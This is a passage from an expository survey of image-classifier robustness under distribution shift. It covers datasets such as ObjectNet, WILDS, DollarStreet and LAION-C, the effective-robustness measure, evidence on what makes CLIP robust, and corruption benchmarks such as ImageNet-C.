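A close copy of ImageNet also reproduces its biases, such as showing chairs upright, from the front and in a dining room. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid these biases by paying people to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app named an object and one of four rooms to put it in, then displayed an animated box showing which of 50 rotations to use and which of three angles to photograph the object from. The app chose all these settings at random. Workers never saw an example photograph, because it might have steered them towards a typical-looking object.

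The ObjectNet team collected 95,824 images from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000 of them, covering 313 classes. Many of the rejected pictures showed a screen instead of a real object. ObjectNet has no training set, and its terms forbid adjusting a model on its images. Each image has a red border one pixel wide so that anyone can recognise a copy that has leaked into training data. Testers must remove this border before running a model on the image.

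Of the 313 classes, 113 match ImageNet classes. On these, six classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's images of the same classes. ResNet-152, a 2016 network, got 29% right. In a preliminary test, seven people averaged about 95% when asked which objects were in a scene.

Barbu and colleagues attributed most of the drop to the three settings they had varied. They ranked the rooms, rotations and viewpoints from best to worst within each class, then averaged over classes. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. This method overstates the effects, because ranking results produces a gap between best and worst even when the setting makes no difference. Each class has about 160 photographs, or roughly 40 per room. If a class had a true accuracy of 29% in every room, chance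 alone would put about 15 points between the best and worst of the four. The reported gap between rooms is therefore weak evidence that rooms matter.

The team's retraining experiment is better evidence that the look of the collection is not the only source of difficulty. As a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet images, they retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of them. Eight images per class raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, whereas the same number had typically added about 37 points on 11 other datasets. With 64 images per class, its accuracy on ObjectNet rose to 50%.

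Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, objected that the comparison did not separate recognising an object from finding it. ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show a small object among others, and a classifier that names one of the others gets no credit. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images from the shared classes and gave models only the contents of the box. Accuracy rose 10 to 15 points above the published results. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% on whole images to 70% on the boxes.

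Cropping raised accuracy more, by 20 to 30 points, when Borji ran both whole and cropped images through the same code. Those whole-image scores were lower than the published ones, possibly because Borji did not average predictions over altered copies of each image. Even if cropping added 30 points to the published scores, at least 15 points of the gap would remain. Cropping also removes the room from the picture, so the gain combines the effects of size, clutter and background.

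Borji also found wrong labels, objects hidden by the hand holding them, and items that people could recognise only by reading the packaging, but he did not count these cases. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many of the same images had wrong labels, and these errors would explain little more than two points of the drop.

In 2019, Barbu and colleagues saw no sign that the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy was closing, but it soon narrowed. CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 72.3% on ObjectNet in 2021, according to figures cited by Richards and colleagues. The two scores cover different classes, so the true gap may not be exactly four points, but it is far below the 40 to 45 points that classifiers of the 2010s lost. The reason CLIP did so much better is less clear, since its training data may already have included many cluttered rooms and odd angles.

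### Cameras in new places

Wildlife cameras allow a cleaner comparison because no photographer decides how to frame the animal. In the 2018 experiment by Beery and colleagues, errors roughly doubled at new sites, even when the team made the task easier. The cameras take short bursts of pictures, and biologists often identify a blurred animal from a clearer picture in the same burst. When the team cropped every image to the animal and counted a burst as correct if the model identified the animal in any of its pictures, the error was 5.5% at familiar sites and 12.1% at new ones.

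At the familiar sites, the team used alternate days for training and testing. Splitting the pictures at a single date had made the test harder, because vegetation and animal populations changed with the seasons. A distribution shift can therefore occur even when the camera stays in one place.

Larger changes in location cause larger drops in accuracy. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, reported that accuracy sometimes falls catastrophically in a new region, and attributed this to both changed backgrounds and species the model had never seen. Errors on unseen species are not failures to recognise familiar objects. They addressed the problem by using a general animal detector to find the animals and then training a classifier on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region.

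Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, included a much bigger camera collection, with 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, among ten datasets chosen to represent shifts that occur in practice. They treat each camera, hospital or country as a domain d with its own distribution P_d. The training data are then a mixture

P_train = Σ q_d P_d,

where q_d is the share of domain d. The test may use domains that have a share of zero in training, such as new cameras. Alternatively, it may use familiar domains in different proportions, in which case the usual score is the accuracy on the worst one. In a satellite-image dataset where models identify land use, for example, accuracy was 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. Training methods designed to cope with distribution shift did not close the gaps.

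WILDS is poor evidence of how often accuracy falls in a new place, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets in which it fell substantially. They list several datasets they left out for lack of a drop, including BDD100K, which tests whether models for self-driving cars recognise objects in new locations. Moving to a new place therefore does not always reduce accuracy.

Researchers were still working on these gaps in 2025 and 2026. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) retrained four versions of CLIP on the WILDS satellite images with an added penalty, and reports consistently better accuracy on countries and dates missing from the training data. This improvement doesn't mean that accuracy now matches accuracy on familiar places.

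### Household objects in different countries

Much of ImageNet came from photographs that people chose to share online, which probably overrepresent homes in richer countries. In a 2019 study cited by Richards and colleagues, Terrance DeVries and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 20 points between regions.

Richards and colleagues tested 98 models on two collections of photographs that people around the world took of things in their own homes. DollarStreet has 38,000 images from 54 countries, and researchers also use it to compare households of different socioeconomic status. GeoDE has 61,000 images from six world regions. Both have fairly even numbers of photographs per region, and image quality is similar across regions, so poor photography is unlikely to explain regional gaps in accuracy.

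The team first compared rates of progress by plotting each model's accuracy on a test against its ImageNet accuracy and taking the slope of the best-fitting line. A model one point better on ImageNet was on average 1.18 points better on ImageNetV2 and 1.46 points better on ObjectNet, but only 0.53 points better on DollarStreet. Their headline result is that progress was up to 2.5 times as fast on standard tests as on the geographic ones. Relative to DollarStreet, these slopes imply ratios of 2.2 for ImageNetV2 and 2.8 for ObjectNet.

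Geographic disparity is the difference between a model's accuracy in its best and worst regions. ResNet convolutional networks averaged a disparity of 14.5 points on DollarStreet and 5.0 on GeoDE. The best CLIP model was more accurate overall but had larger disparities, at 17.0 and 6.5 points. On DollarStreet, the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast for European homes as for African ones. GeoDE showed no such trend.

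The tripling is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that recognises almost nothing fails everywhere and so has a small gap. Some widening is expected as models improve, and accuracy rose for African homes too. But the 17-point gap in one of the strongest models of 2023 is still a problem, and neither larger models nor more training data reduced it.

Retraining on suitable photographs worked better. One ImageNet model got only 23.5% of DollarStreet images right, with a disparity of 17.1 points. Richards and colleagues retrained its last layer, which turns visual features into class scores, on other DollarStreet photographs. Accuracy rose to 76.8% and the disparity fell to 5.5 points. The earlier layers must already have captured much of the information needed to tell these objects apart. Some of the gain probably came from learning how DollarStreet defines its classes, but that can't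 explain all of it, because the same retraining also reduced the disparity on GeoDE from 4.9 points to 1.6.

All 98 models date from 2023 or earlier, and none is a current general-purpose assistant. The study shows that high benchmark scores coexisted with large regional gaps for a decade, but it does not show how large those gaps are now.

### Photographs taken by blind people

Most of these tests use photographs that someone took to build a dataset or to share online. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, instead used pictures that blind people had taken on their phones and sent to sighted helpers for a description. The 2023 dataset, VizWiz-Classification, has 8,900 of these photographs covering 200 ImageNet classes. Three workers checked each picture against a list of possible objects, and the dataset kept a label if at least two of them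 chose it. About a third of the pictures have more than one label, and a model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of them.

The most accurate of the 100 classifiers tested, a 2021 model called VOLO, scored 87.0% on ImageNet and 57.2% on these pictures. Earlier reviewers had recorded flaws such as blur or poor framing in most of the pictures. VOLO's accuracy was 40.8% when something blocked the view, 49.6% on rotated pictures and 56.9% on blurred ones, though only 169 pictures had a blocked view.

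Photographic flaws don't seem to explain most of the drop, because VOLO got only 59.7% of the "clean" pictures right. However, two of the five reviewers were enough to mark a picture as free of flaws, and two were also enough to record a flaw. The published counts imply that at least 1,995 of the 3,949 clean pictures also had a recorded flaw. The ImageNet score is also an imperfect baseline because it covers all 1,000 classes, and these 200 might be harder or easier for VOLO than average even in ordinary photographs.

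Methods designed to make classifiers more robust gave no advantage on these pictures, while training on larger datasets helped a little. The comparison doesn't include vision-language models, which could now describe such pictures for blind users directly. The 30-point drop was measured on supervised classifiers up to about 2022, so it is a poor guide to how well a current assistant would do.

### Why the cause is hard to identify

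New photographs can measure a drop in accuracy, but usually several conditions have changed at once. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of mugs standing upright in kitchens and 40% of mugs lying on their sides in bathrooms. The room might cause the whole difference, or the position might, or each change might be harmless alone and cause errors only in combination. Choosing between these explanations requires pictures of upright mugs in bathrooms and of mugs on their sides in kitchens. Ten such factors with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, of which an old and a new dataset might represent only a few.

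Researchers can attribute a drop in accuracy only to conditions they recorded. Engstrom and colleagues could attribute about eight points of the ImageNetV2 drop to selection frequency because they had measured it in both sets. However, a low frequency only means that fewer people agreed with the label. The reason could be a small object, an unusual pose or a colour filter, which Recht and colleagues suggested but did not test.

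Geographic comparisons have the same problem on a larger scale. A European and an African kitchen in DollarStreet may differ in household income, stove design, surrounding objects, and how often similar kitchens appeared in the training data. A gap in accuracy between regions could be mostly due to differences in household income.

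## Comparing hundreds of models and changing their training data

When a new dataset differs from ImageNet in many ways at once, testing one model on it reveals little about why accuracy fell. Researchers have learned more by running the same tests on hundreds of models to find any that lose less accuracy than the others, and by retraining models on altered image collections to find out why. Training on a wider variety of images helped a lot with new photographs, whereas most methods designed to make classifiers robust had little effect. The same studies suggest that the supposedly unfamiliar images in several popular tests are not as new to models trained on web data as they appear.

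### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 ordinary classifiers trained only on ImageNet, 86 models built with some method for improving robustness, and 30 trained on far more images. For each shifted test set, the team plotted every model's accuracy on that set against its accuracy on ImageNet. A model that was equally accurate on both would lie on the diagonal. All the ordinary classifiers were less accurate on ImageNetV2 and so fell below the diagonal, but their points lay almost perfectly along a straight line.

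Both axes use a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On a plain percentage scale, the trend has to bend as accuracies approach 100%. On the logit scale a straight line fits well. That line gives a baseline β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary classifier whose standard accuracy is x. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model f beats the baseline:

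ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is standard accuracy and acc₂ is shifted accuracy.

Taori and colleagues use two models to explain why this measure is needed. Under a shift, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and the other's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but the first has lost much less accuracy. To quantify the difference, suppose the shift halves the odds of a correct answer for ordinary classifiers.

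| | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Baseline β | Effective robustness ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% (odds 4 to 1) | 75% | 66.7% (odds 2 to 1) | +8.3 points |
| Second model | 90% (odds 9 to 1) | 76% | 81.8% (odds 4.5 to 1) | −5.8 points |

The drop in accuracy would be a poor substitute for ρ. On this baseline, an ordinary classifier at 80% loses 13.3 points and one at 90% loses only 8.2, so the second would look more robust just because it is more accurate. A ratio that some researchers now also call effective robustness has the same problem. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy, which would give the two classifiers scores of 0.83 and 0.91, although ρ is zero for both.

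A method can also raise ρ without being useful, if it lowers accuracy on both tests but lowers it more on the standard test. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test when the method is applied to a model.

### Robustness methods on natural shifts

ImageNet accuracy explained nearly all the variation in ordinary classifiers' accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and ObjectNet (r² = 0.95). Most of the models with robustness methods lay close to the lines fitted to the ordinary classifiers. Among the more accurate models, those furthest above the line (with the highest ρ) had trained on far more images, but their gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line, and some trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. A huge training set did not always help,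 since another network trained on 300 million images from Google was 0.23 points below the line.

Two of the tests took video frames that look almost the same to people and scored each model by its worst answer among them. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered on purpose to cause errors) had an average ρ of 6.7 points on one test and 4.9 on the other. But their relative robustness was negative on average, so ordinary training still gave more correct answers on the shifted frames.

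Robustness to edited images only weakly predicted robustness on new photographs. Among models that used robustness methods or extra data, the correlation between performance on corruptions such as noise and blur and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. For performance on adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Performance on some individual corruptions, including changes in brightness, correlated more strongly with robustness on new photographs, but models trained on those corruptions had no substantial advantage there.

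Dan Hendrycks and colleagues found more transfer to a shift in visual style. Their test set, ImageNet-R, contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and their method, DeepAugment, trains models on synthetically altered images. In Taori and colleagues' analysis, DeepAugment combined with a related method had a ρ of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7, but models trained on extra data did best, reaching up to 29.1. The two groups' results are compatible, since edits that disturb an image's texture might well prepare a model for paintings without helping it with another batch of Flickr photographs. Researchers have to check separately for each natural shift whether synthetic training helps.

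Ordinary training also did well in domain generalisation, a setting more favourable to specialised methods. Here the algorithm receives images from several identified sources, such as photographs and cartoons, and is tested on a source it has never seen. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test suite for this problem. According to Taori and colleagues' summary of the results, plain training to minimise average error did as well as or better than the eight specialised algorithms tested.

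### How widely the linear trend holds

Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) looked for the same linear pattern beyond ImageNet. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, many of them on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes. Their plots use a probit scale, which works much like a logit scale. The R² values below give the share of variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line explains on that scale.

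| Standard test | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of its collection | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Satellite images from later years | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
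| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, training time or number of training images changed its accuracy but kept it on the same line relating accuracy on the original test images to accuracy on the new ones. Older methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line as deep networks. This supports using benchmarks to rank models, at least for these kinds of shift. However, accuracy can still be much lower in the new setting, and finding the line requires testing some models on labelled images from that setting.

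The trend does not hold on Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset in which models decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. Among models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%, so the standard scores would be little help to a hospital choosing among them. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and image the tissue.

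The relationship can also reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, using ten random seeds for each network and between one and ten passes through the data. When they plotted each original network's results separately, nearly every plot showed that models that did better at the familiar hospitals tended to do worse at the new one. The pattern became much clearer when they added models trained with a penalty that makes parallel copies rely on different features.

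In the cow and camel example, this can happen when a model learns to rely more on grass, which raises its accuracy on the benchmark and lowers it when the backgrounds are mixed. Teney and colleagues found reversals of varying strength on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds. Earlier studies could have missed the effect, because the downward trends disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only models trained for ten passes and put all ten original networks in one plot.

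These results don't establish how common reversals are, because the ordinary models in the main experiment covered only a narrow range of standard accuracy and the penalty is designed to produce unusual models. But they do cast doubt on the habit of saving whichever version of a model scores best on familiar data, since that version may do worse in a new place than one saved a few training passes earlier.

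### CLIP rises above the line

On shifted images, the image-text model CLIP exceeded the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score by much more than earlier models had. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) compared OpenAI's best CLIP model with ResNet-101, a supervised classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy of 76.2%. On ObjectNet, ResNet-101 scored 32.6% and CLIP scored 72.3%. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, the scores were 25.2% and 60.2%. Across seven natural shifts, CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted images by up to 75%.

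After these zero-shot tests, the team fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. It rose noticeably on ImageNetV2, whose builders had imitated ImageNet's collection process, but fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. Much of the gain from ImageNet's training images was therefore limited to pictures collected in nearly the same way.

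The experiment also shows a problem with effective robustness as a measure. Adapting the model barely changed its accuracy on the shifted images but raised its ImageNet score, and with it the baseline used to calculate ρ. Its ρ therefore fell to about that of the best earlier ImageNet models. Classifiers trained on ImageNet have an advantage on ImageNet's own test that zero-shot CLIP lacks, so CLIP's baseline is lower, which accounts for part of its high ρ.

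Miller and colleagues observed a similar effect on CIFAR-10. They tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, without further training, on both CIFAR-10 and its later repeat. Nothing in their training favoured either set, and their accuracy fell less from CIFAR-10 to the repeat than that of models trained on CIFAR-10. It still fell, which suggests that the repeat is also somewhat harder for current methods.

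Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on data for a particular task, involves the same trade-off. OpenAI's team found that CLIP's effective robustness faded gradually as they used more labelled ImageNet examples per class. Miller and colleagues describe concurrent work in which models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness as fine-tuning went on. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple remedy called WiSE-FT, which averages the model's weights before and after fine-tuning:

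θ = (1 − α) · θ(zero-shot) + α · θ(fine-tuned),

with α between 0 and 1. The averaged model can keep most of the gain on the task while doing better on shifted images than a normally fine-tuned one. The loss of robustness is therefore not a necessary price of training on a task's own data.

### Images, captions or training method

CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in so many ways that researchers could not tell from its scores alone why it was robust. It trained on 400 million images from a wider range of sources, learned from captions instead of class labels, and used captions again at test time. Its contrastive objective also rewarded it for matching each image to its own caption and not to others. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

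To isolate the effect of captions, they needed images that had both captions and class labels. They traced 463,622 of ImageNet's training images back to Flickr and recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained one model on these images with the captions, using CLIP's method, and another with the class labels. Both followed roughly the same line on most shifts, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

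The reverse experiment kept a more varied set of images and removed most of the language. Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, nearly 15 million captioned Flickr pictures that OpenAI had selected from a larger collection. A CLIP model trained on it scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted sets. For comparison, the team took a model that had learned from the pictures alone and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier, using class labels found by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. The search gave usable labels for 11% of the pictures. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, and its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

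The remaining explanations did no better. Contrastive training on ImageNet's images produced little or no effective robustness. Rewording the test captions sometimes raised ρ, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses would have had the same effect. Taori and colleagues had already tested the number of images by training on random subsets of ImageNet, some as small as 1/32 of the full set. Accuracy fell, but ρ on ImageNetV2 did not change.

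Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution, the kinds of image a model learns from, accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Their experiments support this well, but they used models far less accurate than OpenAI's, so the conclusion depends on the same lines continuing at higher accuracy. Captions may also matter more in other conditions. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) points to a seeming counterexample, in which models trained on many images with descriptive, consistent captions transferred to new tasks better than image-only models did. Even if Fang and colleagues are right, captions are still important indirectly, because they let developers train on hundreds of millions of varied pictures without paying anyone to label them.

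### Removing familiar images from the training data

A varied training set might help a model by teaching it features that work on new kinds of image, or simply by including the kinds of image that appear in the test. OpenAI's team searched CLIP's training data for near-duplicates of test images from 35 datasets. They found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. ObjectNet had no overlap because its photographs were newer than the training set.

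Training images that merely resemble test images can also make a test familiar to a model, so Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed these as well as copies in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They added ImageNet's training images to LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. For each picture in ImageNet-Sketch, they used a CLIP model to find the most similar ImageNet training image, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left a training set no more similar to ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet's is.

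A new CLIP model trained on the remaining images scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2% with the full set. A classifier trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to score about 14%. Close lookalikes therefore explain about five points of CLIP's roughly 36-point lead. For ObjectNet, the same procedure removed only 266,000 images, because relatively few LAION images are closer to ObjectNet's pictures than ImageNet's training images are by this measure of similarity. Removing them hardly changed accuracy (44.0% before, 43.7% after).

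The deletion still left millions of other drawings in the training set. A model could no longer learn from a sketch that closely resembled a test sketch of a dog, but it could still learn how sketches look from sketches of other things. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the images in a deduplicated LAION set were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet's training set.

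They then trained CLIP models on training sets of the same size with different mixtures of styles. The table shows the models' average accuracy on test sets from which the team had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training images (57 million in each set) | Photograph tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

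Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The proportional loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so a larger set of photographs alone would probably not close the gap. Models trained without renditions could still recognize some drawings, but CLIP's high scores on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R owed much to the drawings and paintings in its training data.

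Mayilvahanan and colleagues call CLIP's apparent ability to handle new domains an illusion. This is fair for its results on drawings, but their data support a milder conclusion for photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture. Its training set may still have included unusual viewpoints and cluttered rooms. Removing those would be much harder than removing drawings, because no clear boundary separates ObjectNet-like photographs from others.

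*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examined cases between these two experiments by varying which styles a CLIP model saw in training and then testing it on a style it had not seen. Training on more varied styles helped substantially. Clip art and paintings were especially useful for recognizing sketches, while infographics made little difference. Even with the most varied training, the model did worse than one that had seen similar examples of the test classes.

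Whether a test set is a shift therefore depends on the model's training data as well as on the test. Koh and colleagues describe training data as a mixture of domains. Sketches have a share close to zero for a classifier trained on ImageNet, but they are an ordinary part of LAION. Accuracy can be poor when a domain's share is near zero, as it was for CLIP on handwritten digits. OpenAI's team found almost no images resembling the MNIST digit dataset in CLIP's training data, and CLIP got only 88% of the digits right, which was worse than a basic linear classifier trained on the raw pixels of such digits.

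These experiments were possible because LAION is public. OpenAI's training set for CLIP is proprietary, so outsiders cannot remove images from it. If a model's training data is undisclosed, a high score on an old shifted test could come from real generalisation, familiarity or both.

### Background shortcuts in image-text models

Varied training images do not free a model from shortcuts, and may give it different ones. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued that existing tests were poor at finding CLIP's shortcuts because they were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. Their alternative, CounterAnimal, contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature site iNaturalist. For each kind, one group of photographs shows the animal against a common background and another shows it against a plausible but less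 common one. Polar bears, for example, appear on snow in one group and on grass in the other.

CLIP models of different designs, trained on different web collections, all lost accuracy on the unusual backgrounds. ImageNet classifiers were much less affected. Larger CLIP models and better training data reduced the problem. Wang and colleagues designed CounterAnimal to challenge CLIP, so it corrects the bias of the older tests by introducing a bias in the other direction. The results are therefore better evidence that CLIP has shortcuts of its own than that it relies on shortcuts more than ImageNet classifiers do.

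Two later studies question how much of the drop comes from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes a method that isolates the animal before classifying it. With or without this method, the gap between the two groups was about 10 points for one strong CLIP model and 6 for another. The method should have closed the gap if the background were the whole problem. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop to differences in viewpoint and apparent size, and to confusion between similar species. As is usual with natural photographs, those of polar bears on grass may differ from those on snow in more than the background.

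*From What to How* (2025) searched CLIP models for internal components that contributed unexpectedly strongly to confident answers, and found more than 220 cases of failure. CLIP resisted misleading visual associations better than the linear classifiers in the comparison, but it did significantly worse with words printed in the image and with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Both weaknesses plausibly come from learning from captions, and a test made only of unusual backgrounds would miss them.

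### LAION-C and the search for unfamiliar images

If web collections already contain most ordinary kinds of picture, researchers can test models on kinds that are rare on the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) does this for synthetic shifts. The usual test, ImageNet-C, adds effects such as blur and JPEG compression to ImageNet's validation images. Li and colleagues easily found LAION pictures with similar flaws, so a model trained on LAION has already learned from images like these.

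Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another covers it with patches from other images. Each distortion has five strengths, and models choose among 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat". To check that the images were less familiar, the team compared the distribution of image features in LAION with that in each test. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C, where a larger number means less similar.

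The 58 models in the main comparison mostly did well on ImageNet-C, but their results varied widely on LAION-C. One large model, trained first on LAION and then on ImageNet, got 99.8% of undistorted images right. Retraining it on ImageNet images with the six distortions showed how much usable information the distorted images still contained.

| Distortion | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
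| Stickers (patches from other images) | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes over the image | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The low scores partly reflect how difficult the images were, not just how unfamiliar. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a reference model would have to guess, and an image hidden under stickers would be difficult however often a model had seen stickers. The high scores are more informative because familiarity is unlikely to explain them. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people on these images, which is good evidence that web-trained models can handle some distortions they were not trained on.

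LAION-C can become less useful as a benchmark in the same way as ImageNet-C. Its images have been public since 2025, so later models may have trained on them. Retraining on the distortions raises scores sharply, and Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on the dataset.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still lists ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R as out-of-distribution tests for CLIP models. All four differ from ImageNet, but that does not show that they differ from a CLIP model's training data, and the evidence suggests that this data included similar drawings and paintings.

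## Changing one thing in the image at a time

Researchers edit or render images to separate causes of error that new photographs mix together. They change one property and keep everything else the same, including the correct label. If a model labels the original correctly but the edited version incorrectly, the edit caused the error.

Real photographs rarely allow such comparisons because, as Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Onion*, well-labelled pairs of clean and degraded photographs are nearly impossible to find. Artificially degraded images make the comparisons possible, but Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* that mixed or natural degradations may be closer to what a system encounters in use.

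### Image quality

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their software applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each, producing 75 altered copies of the validation set. Three of the corruptions are kinds of noise, four are blurs, four imitate weather or lighting (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital effects such as JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions.

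Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average would mostly reflect the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each model's errors by those of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. If E(f, s, c) is the top-1 error of model f under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σ E(f, s, c) / Σ E(AlexNet, s, c),

with both sums running over the five severities. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. Here is an invented example for one corruption:

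| | Clean error | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| New network | 20 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 | 280 |

The new network's corruption error is 280/350, or 80%, which means it makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images than AlexNet. It also makes half as many mistakes on clean images. Relative corruption error accounts for this difference by subtracting each network's clean error at every severity, leaving only the errors that corruption adds. For the new network it is (280 − 100)/(350 − 200), or 120%, so corruption reduces its accuracy more than AlexNet's.

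ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), but its mCE was 76.7%. Its advantage over AlexNet was greatest under changes in brightness, where its corruption error was 57%, and smallest under glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, where it was 89%. By the relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

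*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open vision-language models with 49 kinds of image edit in 133 settings. Its main comparison covers nine of the models, which scored 85% to 91% on clean images from MMBench, a test of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Most mild edits did little harm. Even the strongest darkening lowered scores by only 1.6 points on average, and heavy JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point. But the mildest glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points, and the strongest setting of "upsample", a resampling edit, lowered them by 26 to 34 points, depending on the model.

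Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models perform well under changes in colour and tone but poorly under changes that disturb the positions of pixels. They also stress that the visible severity of an edit predicts its effect poorly. This second claim depends on the severity labels, which the experimenters set separately for each edit. The mildest glass blur did more damage than the strongest in all four model families, so the labels do not rank the images by difficulty, at least for this edit.

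Some edits may also change the right answer. Flipping the pictures left to right lowered MMBench scores by 6.9 points and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1, but the answer key stayed the same. A flip changes which object is on the left, and inversion changes the colour of a car, so some of the apparent errors may be correct descriptions of the edited picture.

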